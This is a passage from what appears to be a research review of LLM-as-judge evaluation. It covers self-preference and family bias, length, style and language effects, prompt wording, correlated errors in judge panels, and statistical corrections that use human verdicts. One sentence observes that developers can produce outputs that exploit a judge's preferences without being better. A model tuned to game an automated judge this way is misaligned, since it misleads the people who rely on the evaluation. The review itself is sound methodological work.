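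These results help explain why studies disagree about whether stronger models are fairer. *Beyond the Surface* found less bias in larger models, but its score penalises small models for guessing. Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges*, excluded judges that couldn't recognise clear differences in quality. Across 20 models, they found that greater capability was often unrelated to low bias, or went with higher bias. They compared answers whose average grades from two other models differed by at most 0.25 points out of ten. But those two models differed by 0.54 points on average when grading the same answer, so some of the pairs treated as equal were probably unequal.

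### Where the effect persists

In *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026) tested whether precise criteria prevent self-preference. Twelve judges marked individual criteria as met or not met. Software could determine the correct verdict for instructions such as "no commas" and for tests of computer code. The researchers measured how often each judge wrongly passed failed outputs, then divided the rate for its own outputs by the rate for those of unrelated models, so a ratio of 1 means no self-preference.

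GPT-5 wrongly marked as passed 128 of the 337 code tests (38%) that its own programs failed. It made this mistake on only 1.9% of the tests that unrelated models' programs failed, a ratio of 20. The ratio is so high partly because GPT-5 rarely makes this mistake with other models' code. The ratio's 95% interval, 16.6 to 24.6, is too narrow because the calculation treats the tests as independent, even though each programming problem has about 32 tests.

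Strong models' mistakes may also be harder to spot. To allow for this, Pombal and colleagues compared GPT-5 with three other strong models, using only tests that both programs had failed. The ratio was still between 5 and 12. One plausible cause is that GPT-5 misreads a problem in the same way when it writes the program and when it judges. That would distort a ranking as much as favouritism would, even if the judge never recognised its own work.

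The researchers then looked for features that might explain the bias. The table shows the ratio for different groups of outputs. The length results cover all 12 judges, and the other results cover the nine with publicly available weights. Familiar texts are those to whose wording the judge assigns the highest probability.

| Outputs compared | Simple instructions | Medical advice | Code |
|---|---|---|---|
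| Judge's shortest quarter | 1.07 | 0.96 | 0.90 |
| Judge's longest quarter | 1.02 | 1.10 | 5.32 |
| Most familiar quarter | 0.94 | 1.03 | 1.48 |
| Judge identifies the text as its own | 1.16 | 1.01 | 1.88 |
| Judge doesn't identify it as its own | 1.09 | 0.78 | 0.72 |

Length matters a great deal for code, probably because long programs are harder to check. Familiarity doesn't fully explain the bias there, since the ratio stays above 1 among the most familiar texts. However, a judge's own programs may still be the most familiar within that group. Recognition is most clearly related to self-preference, as in the 2024 study, but it is unclear which causes the other, because a judge might be more inclined to claim a program as its own if it looks correct.

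The medical results are closer to the company's problem because many of the criteria are subjective. After correction for each judge's general strictness, GPT-5 favoured its own outputs by 4.6 points out of 100, and Gemma 3 4B by almost 11. The two Llama judges marked their own failures as passes less often than they did those of unrelated models. The standard here was the majority verdict of five models, because nobody knew the correct verdicts.

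*The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026) also found self-preference in medical answers. Every judge ranked its own answers higher than outside judges did, even when those answers rarely came first. Neither telling the judges who wrote each answer nor removing the rubric eliminated the preference.

Other recent studies found little or no self-preference. After subtracting human scores and the other judges' average, *The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge* found no significant effect for any of three model families, and the largest effect was 0.035 standard deviations. *CAREBench* (2026), a test of how models respond to risks to children, found no strong sign that judges favoured models from their own family. Zarei and colleagues found no aggregate effect in their comparisons of science summaries.

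The study closest to judging fiction is *Generating Constructive Feedback on Stories via Reinforcement Learning* (2026), in which models judged comments on stories. Gemma gave its own family a win rate 3.8 points higher than the other judges did, and Llama gave its own family one 2.6 points higher, but Qwen gave its own family one 2.8 points lower. Differences of this size could decide a close comparison between two versions of a model, but their direction varies, so the company can't correct for self-preference by subtracting a standard amount.

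### Relatives and students

A judge may also favour models from the same developer. In the code tests, GPT-5 was 12 times as likely to pass failed code from GPT-OSS-120B, another OpenAI model, as from an unrelated model. GPT-OSS-120B was nine times as likely to pass GPT-5's failed code, but only six times as likely to pass its own. That difference may be partly because GPT-5's mistakes are harder to spot.

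*The Judge Is Not Impartial* found a similar preference for both models in a judge's family, but one of the two was always the judge itself, so the result doesn't show that the preference extends to the other. *Who Judges Matters* (2026) avoids this problem by never having judges score their own outputs. It also cites evidence that judges favour models that behave like them, so a judge from a different developer isn't necessarily independent.

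A judge can also be linked to the model it evaluates through training data, which is harder to notice. Developers often train a "student" model on text that another model wrote, and *Preference Leakage* (2025) found that judges favour students trained on text from the judge itself or a related model. The study considers cases where the judge and the model that wrote the text are the same, where one derives from the other, and where both belong to the same family.

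This matters to the company even if it builds both versions on its own model. If its engineers trained only the new version on stories written by Claude, a Claude judge might favour that version because its style is familiar. Training both versions on Claude's stories would probably cancel out much of the advantage. The evaluator can't tell from the models' names where the training data came from, and so has to ask the engineers.

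### Choosing and checking a judge

The simplest remedy is to use a judge that is unrelated to either version and whose text the engineers did not use in training. When ranking systems from several developers, the evaluator can exclude from each comparison any judge related to either system. A majority vote of several models reduces self-preference but doesn't always remove it. For GPT-5's code, a vote of five models lowered the ratio from 20 to 4.

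Leaving out related judges is harder with grades, because some judges are stricter than others. Suppose models A, B and C write equally good stories, but as judges A and B give every story a 4 while C gives every story a 3. If no model grades its own story, A's story averages 3.5 from B and C, while C's averages 4 from A and B. C's story scores half a point higher only because C, the strictest judge, didn't grade it. The evaluator can correct for strictness, for example by having all three judges grade the same stories by other writers and subtracting each judge's average on those stories from its other grades.

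Having judges reason before giving a verdict is a less certain remedy. Chen, Wei and colleagues found that it made judges less likely to pick their own wrong answers, with the largest reductions in models trained to reason at length. Roytburg and colleagues repeated the test with their control and called the benefit inconsistent, though their published results are somewhat more favourable. With reasoning, the excess was lower in 11 of 15 combinations of judge and task, including all five on factual knowledge. But in maths it rose from 9 to 19 points for one Qwen model and from −3 to 18 for another. The two sets of results cover different numbers of cases, so the comparison is rough.

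The studies partly measure different things. Reasoning can help a judge find the correct answer and so reject wrong answers from any model, which lowers the raw rate without necessarily reducing the excess. A story has no correct answer, so reasoning may help less there. Pombal and colleagues also found no reduction when they increased the reasoning effort of GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5.

Changing what the judge sees or how it answers can also reduce self-preference. When *Beyond the Surface* had another model rewrite both answers in the same style, one small Llama model's self-preference score fell from 18.7 to 7.2 points. This method is unsuitable for stories, because style is part of what readers are choosing. Yang and colleagues reduced self-preference by 31.5% on average by having judges compare one quality at a time. The company would have to check that this doesn't make the verdicts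 depend more on the order of the stories, as using separate criteria did for most of the judges of science summaries.

If the company has to use a related judge, it needs readers' verdicts on many of the same pairs to detect self-preference. Suppose the judge prefers the new version in 65 of 100 pairs and readers prefer it in 55. They disagree on 26 pairs, and the judge chooses the new version in 18 of those and the old one in eight. The judge's preference rate for the new version is ten percentage points higher than the readers', but the 95% interval for that difference runs from about 0 to 20, so 100 pairs are barely enough to detect even a large bias.

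The company should also run an unrelated judge on the same 100 pairs. If that judge picks the new version in about 55, the company can switch to it. If it also picks the new version in 65, the excess probably has little to do with authorship, and switching judges won't remove it. Readers could focus on the pairs where the two judges disagree, but they should also read a random sample of the rest, because both judges may be wrong in the same way.

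## How do length, style and the form of the question change the verdict?

A judge with no link to either version may still favour one for its length or confident tone. How the evaluator asks the question can strengthen or weaken this preference.

### AlpacaEval's length correction

In AlpacaEval, an automatic test of chatbots from 2023, a model answers 805 instructions. A judge based on GPT-4 Turbo estimates the probability that each answer is better than a fixed baseline model's answer, and the average of these probabilities is the win rate. The designers randomised the order of the answers but did not control for length, because people, like the judge, had tended to prefer longer answers. Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024) tested the effect of length in *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*. The baseline model, a version of GPT-4, scored 64.3% against its own ordinary answers when they told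 it to answer in as much detail as possible, and 22.9% when they told it to be concise.

Their correction is a regression that splits each verdict into three parts:

log-odds of a win = difference between the models + *a* × tanh(*d*) + effect of the instruction

The log-odds are the logarithm of the ratio of wins to losses, so 0 means an even chance. The length difference *d* is in standard deviations, and *a* measures how strongly the verdicts depend on it. The tanh function levels off at 1, so a difference of one standard deviation counts as 0.76 and a difference of two as only 0.96. The last term allows for instructions that suit one model better than the other.

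Suppose the company fits this regression to its stories without the last term and gets a difference of 0.1 between the versions and an *a* of 0.5. When the new version's story is one standard deviation longer, the log-odds are 0.1 + 0.5 × 0.76 = 0.48, which gives it a 62% chance of winning. With the length difference set to zero, the log-odds are 0.1 and the chance is 52%. The corrected win rate is the average of these equal-length predictions.

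With the length correction, the baseline model's scores ranged only from 41.9% to 51.6%. The rank correlation between AlpacaEval and Chatbot Arena rose from 0.94 to 0.98 across 38 models, although the p-value for that improvement was 0.07, and Arena voters may like long answers too. Some of the effect of length remained after the correction. *Following Length Constraints in Instructions* (2024) reports that one model's corrected win rate still moved between 23% and 29% when its length instructions changed.

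### A large effect in one study and almost none in another

In 2026, Zarei and colleagues found that length still strongly affected the judges' verdicts. The first drafts of their science summaries often missed the target of a tenth of the article's length, and GLM-4.5-Air came within 10% of it only 7% of the time. When the judges compared these drafts, the longer summary won about 74% of the decided pairs, although winners were only 13 or 14 words longer than losers on average. The researchers then used a program to count the words and return each summary for revision until it met the target. After that, the longer summary won about 57% of the time, and winners were about one word longer.

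A longer summary may win because it looks more thorough or because it includes another finding from the article. Making the summaries equal in length removes both advantages, so the drop does not show that the judges had been wrong. Only human verdicts on the first drafts could distinguish between the two explanations.

Norman and colleagues found almost no effect of length. They correlated the difference in length between two MT-Bench answers with the verdict, and the correlation was below 0.011 for all 21 judges. Zarei and colleagues used essentially the same statistic and got about 0.25 before they equalised the lengths. The choice of judges can't explain the gap, because both studies used GPT-4o-mini and GPT-OSS-120B.

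Differences in the material probably explain some of this. MT-Bench answers come from models of very different ability, so many pairs are decided by quality regardless of length. The summaries were close in quality, so length could matter more, and an extra sentence in a summary usually adds information. The prompt may also have contributed, since Norman and colleagues used only one rubric.

Word count is also a crude measure of what judges favor. In *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?*, Xu, Zeng and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-4o-mini pairs of answers with equal content, one of which was more elaborate. It chose the more elaborate answer every time but marked answers down for obvious filler. These two effects could partly cancel in a set that contains both kinds of long answer.

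The correlations that Norman and colleagues report are also closer to zero than chance would normally produce. With 2,391 pairs, random variation has a standard deviation of about 0.02, yet all 21 values are within about 0.01 of zero. This could be partly because the judges saw the same pairs, so their values would tend to move together, but it could also be due to a calculation error. Each judge saw every pair in both orders. If the calculation did not reverse the length difference when the answers swapped places, a judge's two verdicts would cancel out, and the correlation would be near zero however much the judge liked long answers. The result therefore does not prove that length bias has gone.

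### Confident tone, authority and formatting

In *Toward robust LLM-based judges*, Zhou, Huang and colleagues (2026) tested length and style by rewriting pairs of answers that people had already compared. A model removed a cue, such as confident wording, from the better answer and added it to the worse one. The researchers kept a pair only if Gemini 2.5 Pro still preferred the answer people had chosen. They then counted how many of each judge's correct verdicts became wrong.

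| Judge | Length | Claimed authority | Attractive formatting | Confident tone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 11.2% | 3.1% | 22.1% | 5.9% |
| Kimi K2 | 13.0% | 5.8% | 12.2% | 9.0% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 22.5% | 10.6% | 17.6% | 11.6% |
| o4-mini | 30.5% | 5.6% | 13.7% | 10.3% |
| Qwen3-8B | 41.2% | 12.9% | 22.4% | 17.7% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 66.0% | 28.2% | 41.1% | 35.3% |

Formatting and length affected the stronger judges more than confidence or invented references did. Models trained specifically as judges were mostly worse than general models. Prometheus, one of these specialized judges, lost 42% of its correct verdicts across all 12 cues in the study, while Claude lost 10%.

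These rates overstate the bias of the best judges, because some verdicts changed from wrong to right. Claude had 384 changes for the worse and 291 for the better, so its accuracy fell by only about two percentage points over 4,504 comparisons. Many of its changes may have come from inconsistency on close pairs. GPT-3.5 had 1,087 changes for the worse and 118 for the better, which shows a clear bias. But the test could miss biases that the other judges share with Gemini 2.5 Pro, because the filter removed any pair on which the cue had misled Gemini.

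All these judges date from 2025 or earlier. Zhao, Wang and Chen (2026), in *Debiasing as a Measurement Intervention*, tested newer ones on answers with the same content but different displays of evidence, such as source titles and sentence numbers, so the right verdict was a tie. On 200 pairs of answers to general-knowledge questions, GPT-5.5 chose the answer with citations 85.8% of the time, Claude Sonnet 4.6 50.9% and DeepSeek V4-Flash 47.2%. Length alone does not explain the effect, because adding text without source labels did not fully reproduce it, while source titles alone had one of the strongest effects.

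A company that offers diet advice has to decide whether a judge's preference for answers with references is a bias. If clients need to check the advice, a real reference makes an answer better, and the evaluator should test whether the judge can tell real references from ones added only for appearance. If only the accuracy of the advice matters, the evaluator can remove the references from both answers before the judge sees them.

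### The language of the answer

Judges can also favour a language. In *Fairness or Fluency?*, Zhou, Luo and colleagues (2026) gave seven models pairs of answers to exam questions in 15 languages, with one correct answer in each pair. When both answers were in the same language, the judges were most accurate in European languages, less accurate in Asian ones and least accurate in Swahili and Yoruba. The gap was larger in subjects such as psychology and business than in mathematics.

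In another test, one answer was in English and the other was not. The correct answer was in English half the time, and a fair judge would be equally accurate in both cases. A judge that is right 90% of the time when the correct answer is in English and 70% when it isn't would pick the English answer in (90 + 30)/2 = 60% of pairs, instead of the correct 50%. When the questions were in English, most of the models favored English answers in this way. When the questions were in the other language, some models still favored English answers, while others favored answers in that language.

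One possible cause is that judges favour text that is predictable to them, and English is usually the most predictable language. But a preference for English remained when the researchers compared answers that were equally predictable to the judge. A company that publishes stories in several languages should therefore check the judge against readers separately in each language, and avoid comparing stories across languages.

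### Telling the judge to ignore the cue

The easiest remedy is to tell the judge to disregard length, polish or citations. Zhao and colleagues tried five prompts of increasing strictness, and the strictest eliminated the preference for citations. To see what else that prompt did, they used 100 pairs in which both answers reached the right conclusion but the one with citations left out a step in the reasoning. Two people, working separately, both preferred the complete answer in 91 pairs.

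Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.5 chose the complete answer every time with the plain prompt, even though the other answer had citations. With a prompt that put correctness first, Claude chose the complete answer 71.5% of the time and called the rest ties. With the strictest prompt, Claude chose it 11% of the time and GPT-5.5 2%. The judges were following instructions, since both answers reached correct conclusions, but they no longer reported a difference that people could see. Testing the judges on plainly wrong answers would not have revealed the problem, because their accuracy on those stayed at 93% or higher.

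The citations therefore decided pairs that were equal or nearly equal, but had little influence when one answer was clearly more complete. An evaluator who adds a warning to the prompt should test it on both kinds of pair. The number of ties should rise among pairs of equal quality but not among pairs where people see a difference.

Zhao and colleagues also tried splitting the judging into two calls. The first turns each answer into a plain record of its conclusion, its reasoning and anything missing, and the second compares the records. The three commercial judges then chose the complete answer in at least 97% of cases and never chose the one with citations. This method costs more than five times as much as a single call, and the first call does part of the judging by noting what is missing. It would not work for stories, because a plain record leaves out most of what readers enjoy.

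### When longer really is better

A statistical correction has a similar problem, because length or detail may be part of quality. Suppose a judge prefers a long story to a short one in 73% of repeated comparisons, which is a log-odds of about 1. The long story may be better by one unit, the stories may be equally good and the judge may favor the extra length by one unit, or quality and length may each contribute half a unit. All three explanations predict the same verdicts.

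Xu and colleagues prove that this holds for any number of stories and comparisons if each story has its own quality and a fixed length. In their tests, collecting 26 times as many comparisons added no information about the split between quality and length. Anyone correcting for length therefore has to assume a split, usually by supposing that quality and length are unrelated. AlpacaEval's regression can estimate an effect of length because it gives each model a single strength rather than one per answer. This requires assuming that, on a given kind of instruction, a model's longer answers are no better than its shorter ones.

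The assumption holds in some collections and fails in others. Xu and colleagues built sets of 30 answers from true and false statements, and added empty elaboration to some answers regardless of how many of their statements were true. Five answers in each set contained only true statements. GPT-4o-mini's verdicts identified 56% of these true answers without a correction and 76% with one. For Llama 3.1 8B, the share rose from 50% to 82%. GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 found all five with or without a correction.

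On SummEval, the result was the opposite. People gave longer summaries higher scores, and the fitted coefficient for length was 0.79. Correcting for length reduced the share of the best summaries that the method found, from 0.52 to 0.43. The test covered only 20 articles, so the size of the loss is uncertain. The correction also caused a loss on a set of chatbot answers ranked by GPT-4, from 0.58 to 0.52. In simulations, the correction began to do harm once the correlation between quality and length passed a threshold, which ranged from 0.22 to 0.60 depending on the set-up.

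### Data that separate bias from quality

One way to measure a judge's preference for length is to show it a short and a long version of the same content. Because only the elaboration differs, the verdict shows how much the judge favors it. Whether this preference is a bias depends on how people compare the same two versions, since they may also find the longer one clearer. The method suits factual answers better than fiction, because lengthening a story by a third usually changes its content.

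For stories, the evaluator needs readers' verdicts on ordinary pairs. Suppose readers prefer the longer story in 58 of 100 pairs and the judge picks it in 70. The judge then favors length by 12 points more than readers do. A correction that made length irrelevant would lower the judge's figure to about 50, which would also remove the eight-point preference for length that readers share.

Xu and colleagues turned this into a rule that applies a correction only if the corrected result agrees with a few trusted verdicts at least as well as the uncorrected one does. With ten or more trusted verdicts per set, the rule applied no harmful corrections in 60 sets, which is consistent with a true rate of harmful corrections of up to 6%. But when a correction would have helped, the rule applied it only 34% of the time with ten trusted verdicts and 59% with 40.

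### Choices or grades

Pairwise choices pick up small differences, which can include ones that shouldn't matter. Tripathi, Wadhwa and colleagues (2025), in *Pairwise or Pointwise?*, recorded which of two MT-Bench answers a judge preferred, then had another model make the losing answer more assertive, wordier or more flattering. The judge switched its preference to the rewritten answer in about 35% of pairs when it compared the two directly, and in about 9% when it graded each answer separately from 1 to 7.

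The four judges were open-weight models from 2024, and the test did not establish whether rewriting had improved some of the answers. Grades may also have looked robust partly because they are insensitive. When two answers followed their formatting instructions equally well, judges gave them the same grade 85% to 93% of the time, but called a tie in only 2% to 7% of direct comparisons. The equal grades were correct for these pairs, but a judge that gives equal grades so readily is likely to miss small real differences too.

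Style influenced judges even when the prompt gave a precise criterion. In the formatting test, the prompt named one criterion, whether the answer followed the formatting instructions, and told judges not to let length influence them. In direct comparisons, they still tended to prefer the assertive, wordy or flattering version. Developers can therefore produce outputs that exploit a judge's preferences without being any better.

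The company still needs pairwise choices to tell its two versions apart, but it can also grade a sample of the same stories one at a time as a check. If the new version wins the comparisons but its grades are no higher, the difference may be small or superficial, and readers should look at some of those pairs.

### How many grades a judge really uses

The permitted verdicts limit what a judge can express. In *The Format is the Filter*, Gondara, Novikova and colleagues (2026) had three judges assess 15,406 answers to 4,000 requests using several verdict formats. For each format, they calculated the chance that two random answers would get the same grade. One divided by this chance is the number of grades the judge effectively uses. If the chance is 0.143, for example, the judge separates answers about as well as if it used seven grades equally often (1/0.143 ≈ 7).

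| Format | Chance that two answers get the same grade | Grades effectively used | Requests with a tie for the best answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accept or reject | 50–58% | 1.7–2.0 | 77–78% |
| 1 to 5 | 24–30% | 3.3–4.2 | 60–66% |
| 0 to 100 | 10–14% | 7.0–9.9 | 40–47% |

A scale from 0 to 100 has only about two to three times the resolution of a five-point scale, not 20 times, mainly because judges nearly always chose multiples of five. If judges can only accept or reject, an evaluator who wants the best of about four answers would have to pick at random among the accepted ones for most requests. Averaging the possible grades, weighted by the probability that the model assigns to each, breaks many of these ties.

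With two of the three judges, the answer rated highest on the 100-point scale was also the one GPT-4 had rated highest earlier about 61% of the time, compared with 58% on the five-point scale and 50% for accept or reject. The study has no human ratings, so it can't show which format best matches human judgment. When the researchers trained models on the answers each format selected, they found no reliable difference between the formats.

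In *Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), twelve graduate students and six models graded 150 items on three scales, with fractions allowed. Agreement between the two groups' average grades was highest on the scale from 0 to 5, with an intraclass correlation of 0.853, compared with 0.840 on the scale from 0 to 100 and 0.805 on the scale from 0 to 10. Unlike an ordinary correlation, this measure falls when one group grades consistently higher than the other.

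These differences are small, and with 150 items each figure is uncertain by about 0.05 either way. The students changed scales too, and they agreed with one another slightly less on the 0 to 10 scale, so part of the drop may come from their ratings. The best scale also varied with the material. It was 0 to 10 for chatbot answers from MT-Bench, but with only 25 items that result could easily be chance.

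The study gives stronger evidence against mixing scales. After conversion to a common range, a model's MT-Bench grades on the three scales agreed with each other at only 0.74 on average, compared with about 0.94 when it rated the similarity of two sentences. The company should use one scale for both versions and not compare the results with grades from another scale.

### The wording of the prompt

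Small changes in wording can matter as much as the scale. In *LLM Judges Are Unreliable*, Padolsey describes tests of about a dozen models from 2025 for the Collective Intelligence Project, a research organisation. Changing the labels from "Response A" and "Response B" to "(A)" and "(B)" could shift how often the models chose one position by five to ten percentage points. Telling the models to avoid position bias raised their preference for the second option by more than five points with one set of labels and had different effects with others.

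Small changes to a rubric can also change the grade. One model gave an argument 5 out of 5 for clarity when that was the only criterion, but 4 when it graded the same argument on several criteria at once. On average, the grade for clarity was about 3.5% lower when clarity came last in the list. When a text was graded for sexism, the average was 1.68 on a scale from 1 to 5, but the equivalent of 3.17 on a scale from A to E. These are brief reports of informal tests, so the exact figures matter less than the variety of small changes that had an effect.

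The company can limit the problem by trying several reasonable prompts on pairs that its readers have already judged, choosing one, and measuring how well the resulting verdicts match readers' choices on other pairs. It should then use the same wording for every comparison and publish that wording with the result. Running a second reasonable prompt on a sample of the final pairs takes little extra work, and if that prompt reverses the overall result, the company should let readers decide.

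## How many model verdicts can be combined with a few human ones?

The company now has a model judge, a tested prompt and perhaps 100 pairs of stories that readers have compared. The judge can compare thousands more pairs at little cost, but more verdicts won't remove its biases. The company can add other judges in the hope that their errors cancel out, or use the readers' verdicts to measure the judge's errors and correct for them.

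### Several judges as a panel

Suppose three judges each pick the story that readers prefer in 75% of pairs. If their errors are independent, all three are right in 0.75³ = 42% of pairs and exactly two are right in 3 × 0.75² × 0.25 = 42%, so the majority is right 84% of the time. If they always err on the same pairs, the majority is right 75% of the time, the same as a single judge.

*Replacing Judges with Juries* (Verga, Hofstätter and colleagues, 2024) argued for such panels when GPT-4 was the usual judge. Its panel of three smaller models (Command R, Claude 3 Haiku and GPT-3.5) cost less than a seventh as much as GPT-4. The panel's ranking of chatbots had a correlation of 0.78 with Chatbot Arena's, compared with 0.67 for GPT-4's ranking. On one set of factual questions, where the judges checked answers against a reference, the panel's kappa with people was 0.76 and GPT-4's was 0.63. But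 Haiku alone reached 0.75, and GPT-4 reached 0.73 with an added instruction not to overthink, so most of the panel's advantage on those questions came from GPT-4's original prompt.

### Shared errors

A panel's benefit depends on its members making different mistakes. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) examined 71 models' answers to multiple-choice questions with three wrong options each. When two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with the 33% expected from picking among the wrong options at random. More accurate models shared more of their errors, even when they came from different developers.

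Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, found the same trend with a different measure of similarity. They also had nine judges mark the answers of 39 models. Judges gave higher marks to models whose mistakes resembled their own, even after the researchers controlled for accuracy. Several judges that resemble one another could therefore all favour the same system.

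Because of the design effect, adding model judges can help little, just as adding raters on the same pairs can. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) had nine judges from seven model families decide whether one sentence follows from another, and compared their answers with the majority label of 100 people. The judges' errors had an average pairwise correlation of 0.39, so the nine were equivalent to 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.39) = 2.2 independent judges. At that correlation, any number of judges would be equivalent to at most 1/0.39 = 2.6 independent ones.

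The panel was right on 72.0% of the items and its best member on 71.8%. On a second dataset, the best member was right on 84.2% and the panel on 77.7%. Kohli used the correct labels to identify the best member, which a company can't do without human verdicts. Weighting the judges more cleverly closed at most 11% of the gap in accuracy between the panel and nine independent judges. Even when all nine of the panel's judges agreed, they were wrong 9% of the time.

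Some of these shared errors may be on items where people were nearly evenly split. To allow for this, Kohli grouped the items by how much people disagreed. Disagreement explained 7% of the gap with three groups and 13.5% with ten, so finer groups might explain more, but probably not most of it.

In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) tested newer models on pairs of answers. The table shows their results for 400 pairs from RewardBench.

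| Judges | Average error correlation | Worth in independent judges | Average accuracy of one judge | Accuracy of the majority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five small open-weight models | 0.20 | 2.8 | 66% | 70.5% |
| Three Gemini models | 0.42 | 1.6 | 87% | 88.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 | 0.56 | 1.4 | 92% | 93.3% |
| All eleven | 0.19 | 3.8 | 78% | 91.5% |

Three independent judges, each 92% accurate, would reach 98% by majority vote, but GPT, Claude and Grok reached only 93.3%. On 300 pairs from a safety dataset, the same three averaged 71%, and their majority vote was right on only 68%. The last row shows that a more varied panel isn't necessarily more accurate. Adding weaker judges introduced different kinds of errors but also increased the number of errors.

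Changing the kind of judge may not help either. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found that language models repeated nearly all the confident errors of a decision model, another type of automatic judge, so passing cases between the two brought only small gains.

Adding more models to a panel soon brings little improvement. In *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?*, Li, Yu and Li (2026) tested how well the votes of 32 models reproduced the spread of human opinion on three language tasks. The models came about as close as two to four randomly chosen people would, and the researchers estimated that adding unlimited models of the same kind would improve the match by only about 4% to 6%. Replacing one or two strong but redundant judges with weaker, more distinctive ones helped smaller panels.

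As with readers' votes, treating several judges' votes on the same pair as independent overstates the evidence. When Hossain and colleagues treated votes this way with ten judges and samples of 100 pairs from one part of RewardBench, 79% of the tests were significant. Counting each pair once reduced this to 52%. The company should therefore average its judges' votes on each pair and treat the average as a single verdict.

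### What can be checked without human verdicts

Disagreement within a panel can still show which verdicts are doubtful. Ba, Mancenido and Pan (2026), in *Can We Trust This Evaluation?*, give each panel verdict a risk score based on three signs of trouble:

- The panel as a whole has no clear preference.
- A judge is uncertain, or its confidence doesn't fit what the other judges' verdicts would predict.
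- The verdict tends to shift when the order of the answers or the rubric changes.

On Chatbot Arena, the majority of 17 judges disagreed with the human voter on 34% of pairs. The rate was 19.5% in the half of the pairs with the lowest risk scores, which implies about 49% in the other half, little better than chance. A simpler uncertainty measure based on the judges' votes did nearly as well, with 22% disagreement in the half it rated least uncertain. The risk score also requires the probability that each judge assigns to each verdict, which some providers don't disclose.

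No score of this kind can reliably detect an error that every judge makes confidently under all the conditions tested. For example, if all the company's judges favor an ornate style that bores readers, the risk score may still be low.

Checks without human verdicts are better at finding faulty judges. In *Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth*, DeShong, Kannan and colleagues (2026) screened five judges of an AI coach for dental hygiene students. They first looked for missing, duplicated or constant scores. They then compared three locally run judges with two commercial ones, tested for favouritism towards related models, and checked whether the choice between two versions of the coach depended on the judge.

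The screening showed that one coach's answers were sometimes cut off and one commercial judge reported invented facts that no other judge found. Two local judges passed the comparison with the commercial judges on six of seven measures. A pass meant only that the researchers detected no difference from the commercial judges' agreement with each other, and all of these judges could share the same errors. The final stage, comparison with dental experts, has not yet taken place, so the screening can rule out bad judges but can't show that the remaining ones are right.

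### Correcting the judge with 100 readers' verdicts

Suppose the judge compares 1,000 pairs and prefers the new version in 62%. The company draws another 100 pairs at random from the same pool, and both the judge and a reader compare each one. Each pair has a different reader, and there are no ties.

| | Judge prefers new | Judge prefers old | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reader prefers new | 51 | 9 | 60 |
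| Reader prefers old | 12 | 28 | 40 |
| Total | 63 | 37 | 100 |

The judge agrees with the readers on 51 + 28 = 79 pairs. Epidemiologists have long corrected for imperfect tests when estimating how common a disease is, and the same error-rate correction works here. The judge picks the new version in 51/60 = 85% of the pairs where readers prefer it, and in 12/40 = 30% of the pairs where they don't. If readers' true win rate for the new version is *t*, the judge's win rate should be 0.85*t* + 0.30(1 − *t*). Setting this equal to 0.62 gives

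*t* = (0.62 − 0.30) / (0.85 − 0.30) = 58%.

*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) gives a formula for the uncertainty of this estimate, which here produces a standard error of 7.9 percentage points. The 100 readers' verdicts alone give 60% with a standard error of 4.9 points, so the correction makes the estimate less precise. The 30% is estimated from just 40 pairs, and dividing by 0.55 almost doubles any error in the numerator. The method also doesn't use the most direct evidence, which is that readers preferred the new version in 60 of 100 pairs.

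A simpler correction subtracts the average difference between the judge and the readers. On the 100 shared pairs, the judge picked the new version 63 times and the readers 60 times, so the judge's rate is three points too high. Subtracting three points from the judge's overall rate of 62% gives 59%. This is prediction-powered inference, a general method for combining many predictions with a few trusted measurements. The corrected estimate has a standard error of 4.8 points, barely smaller than the standard error from the readers' verdicts alone.

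The best weighting uses only part of the judge's information:

estimate = readers' rate + *w* × (judge's rate on the 1,000 pairs − judge's rate on the 100 pairs)

A weight *w* of 0 ignores the judge, and a weight of 1 gives the simple subtraction. The weight with the smallest standard error is

*w* = covariance / [(1 + 100/1,000) × variance of the judge's verdicts]

The covariance measures how much the judge's verdicts vary with the readers'. It is the share of pairs in which both prefer the new version, minus the share expected if their verdicts were independent: 0.51 − 0.60 × 0.63 = 0.132. The variance is 0.63 × 0.37 = 0.233, so *w* is 0.51. The estimate is then 0.60 + 0.51 × (0.62 − 0.63) = 59.5%, with a standard error of 4.1 points. Reaching this precision with readers' verdicts alone would take about 140 pairs, so the 1,000 model verdicts improve precision as much as about 40 extra human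 ones would.

| Method | Win rate | Standard error, in points | Approximate 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge alone | 62.0% | 1.5 | 59% to 65% |
| Readers alone | 60.0% | 4.9 | 50% to 70% |
| Error-rate correction | 58.2% | 7.9 | 43% to 74% |
| Average difference subtracted | 59.0% | 4.8 | 50% to 68% |
| Best weighting | 59.5% | 4.1 | 51% to 68% |

The confidence interval computed from the model judge's verdicts alone is the narrowest but the least trustworthy, because it accounts for random variation in which pairs were sampled but not for the judge's bias.

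### When each correction works

In *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026) prove that in large samples the subtraction always has a smaller variance than the error-rate correction. They also show that for two-way verdicts the best weighting is as precise as any standard method can be without further assumptions. Lee and colleagues still prefer the error-rate correction because it can remain valid when the labelled pairs differ from the rest.

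Suppose the company reuses 100 pairs from an older test in which readers preferred the new version 40 times. The judge still picks the new version in 85% of the pairs where readers preferred it and 30% of the others. It would have picked the new version in 0.85 × 40 + 0.30 × 60 = 52 of those pairs, so it would seem to overstate the new version's win rate by 12 points. Subtraction would give 62 − 12 = 50%, and the best weighting about 45%. The error-rate correction would still give 58%.

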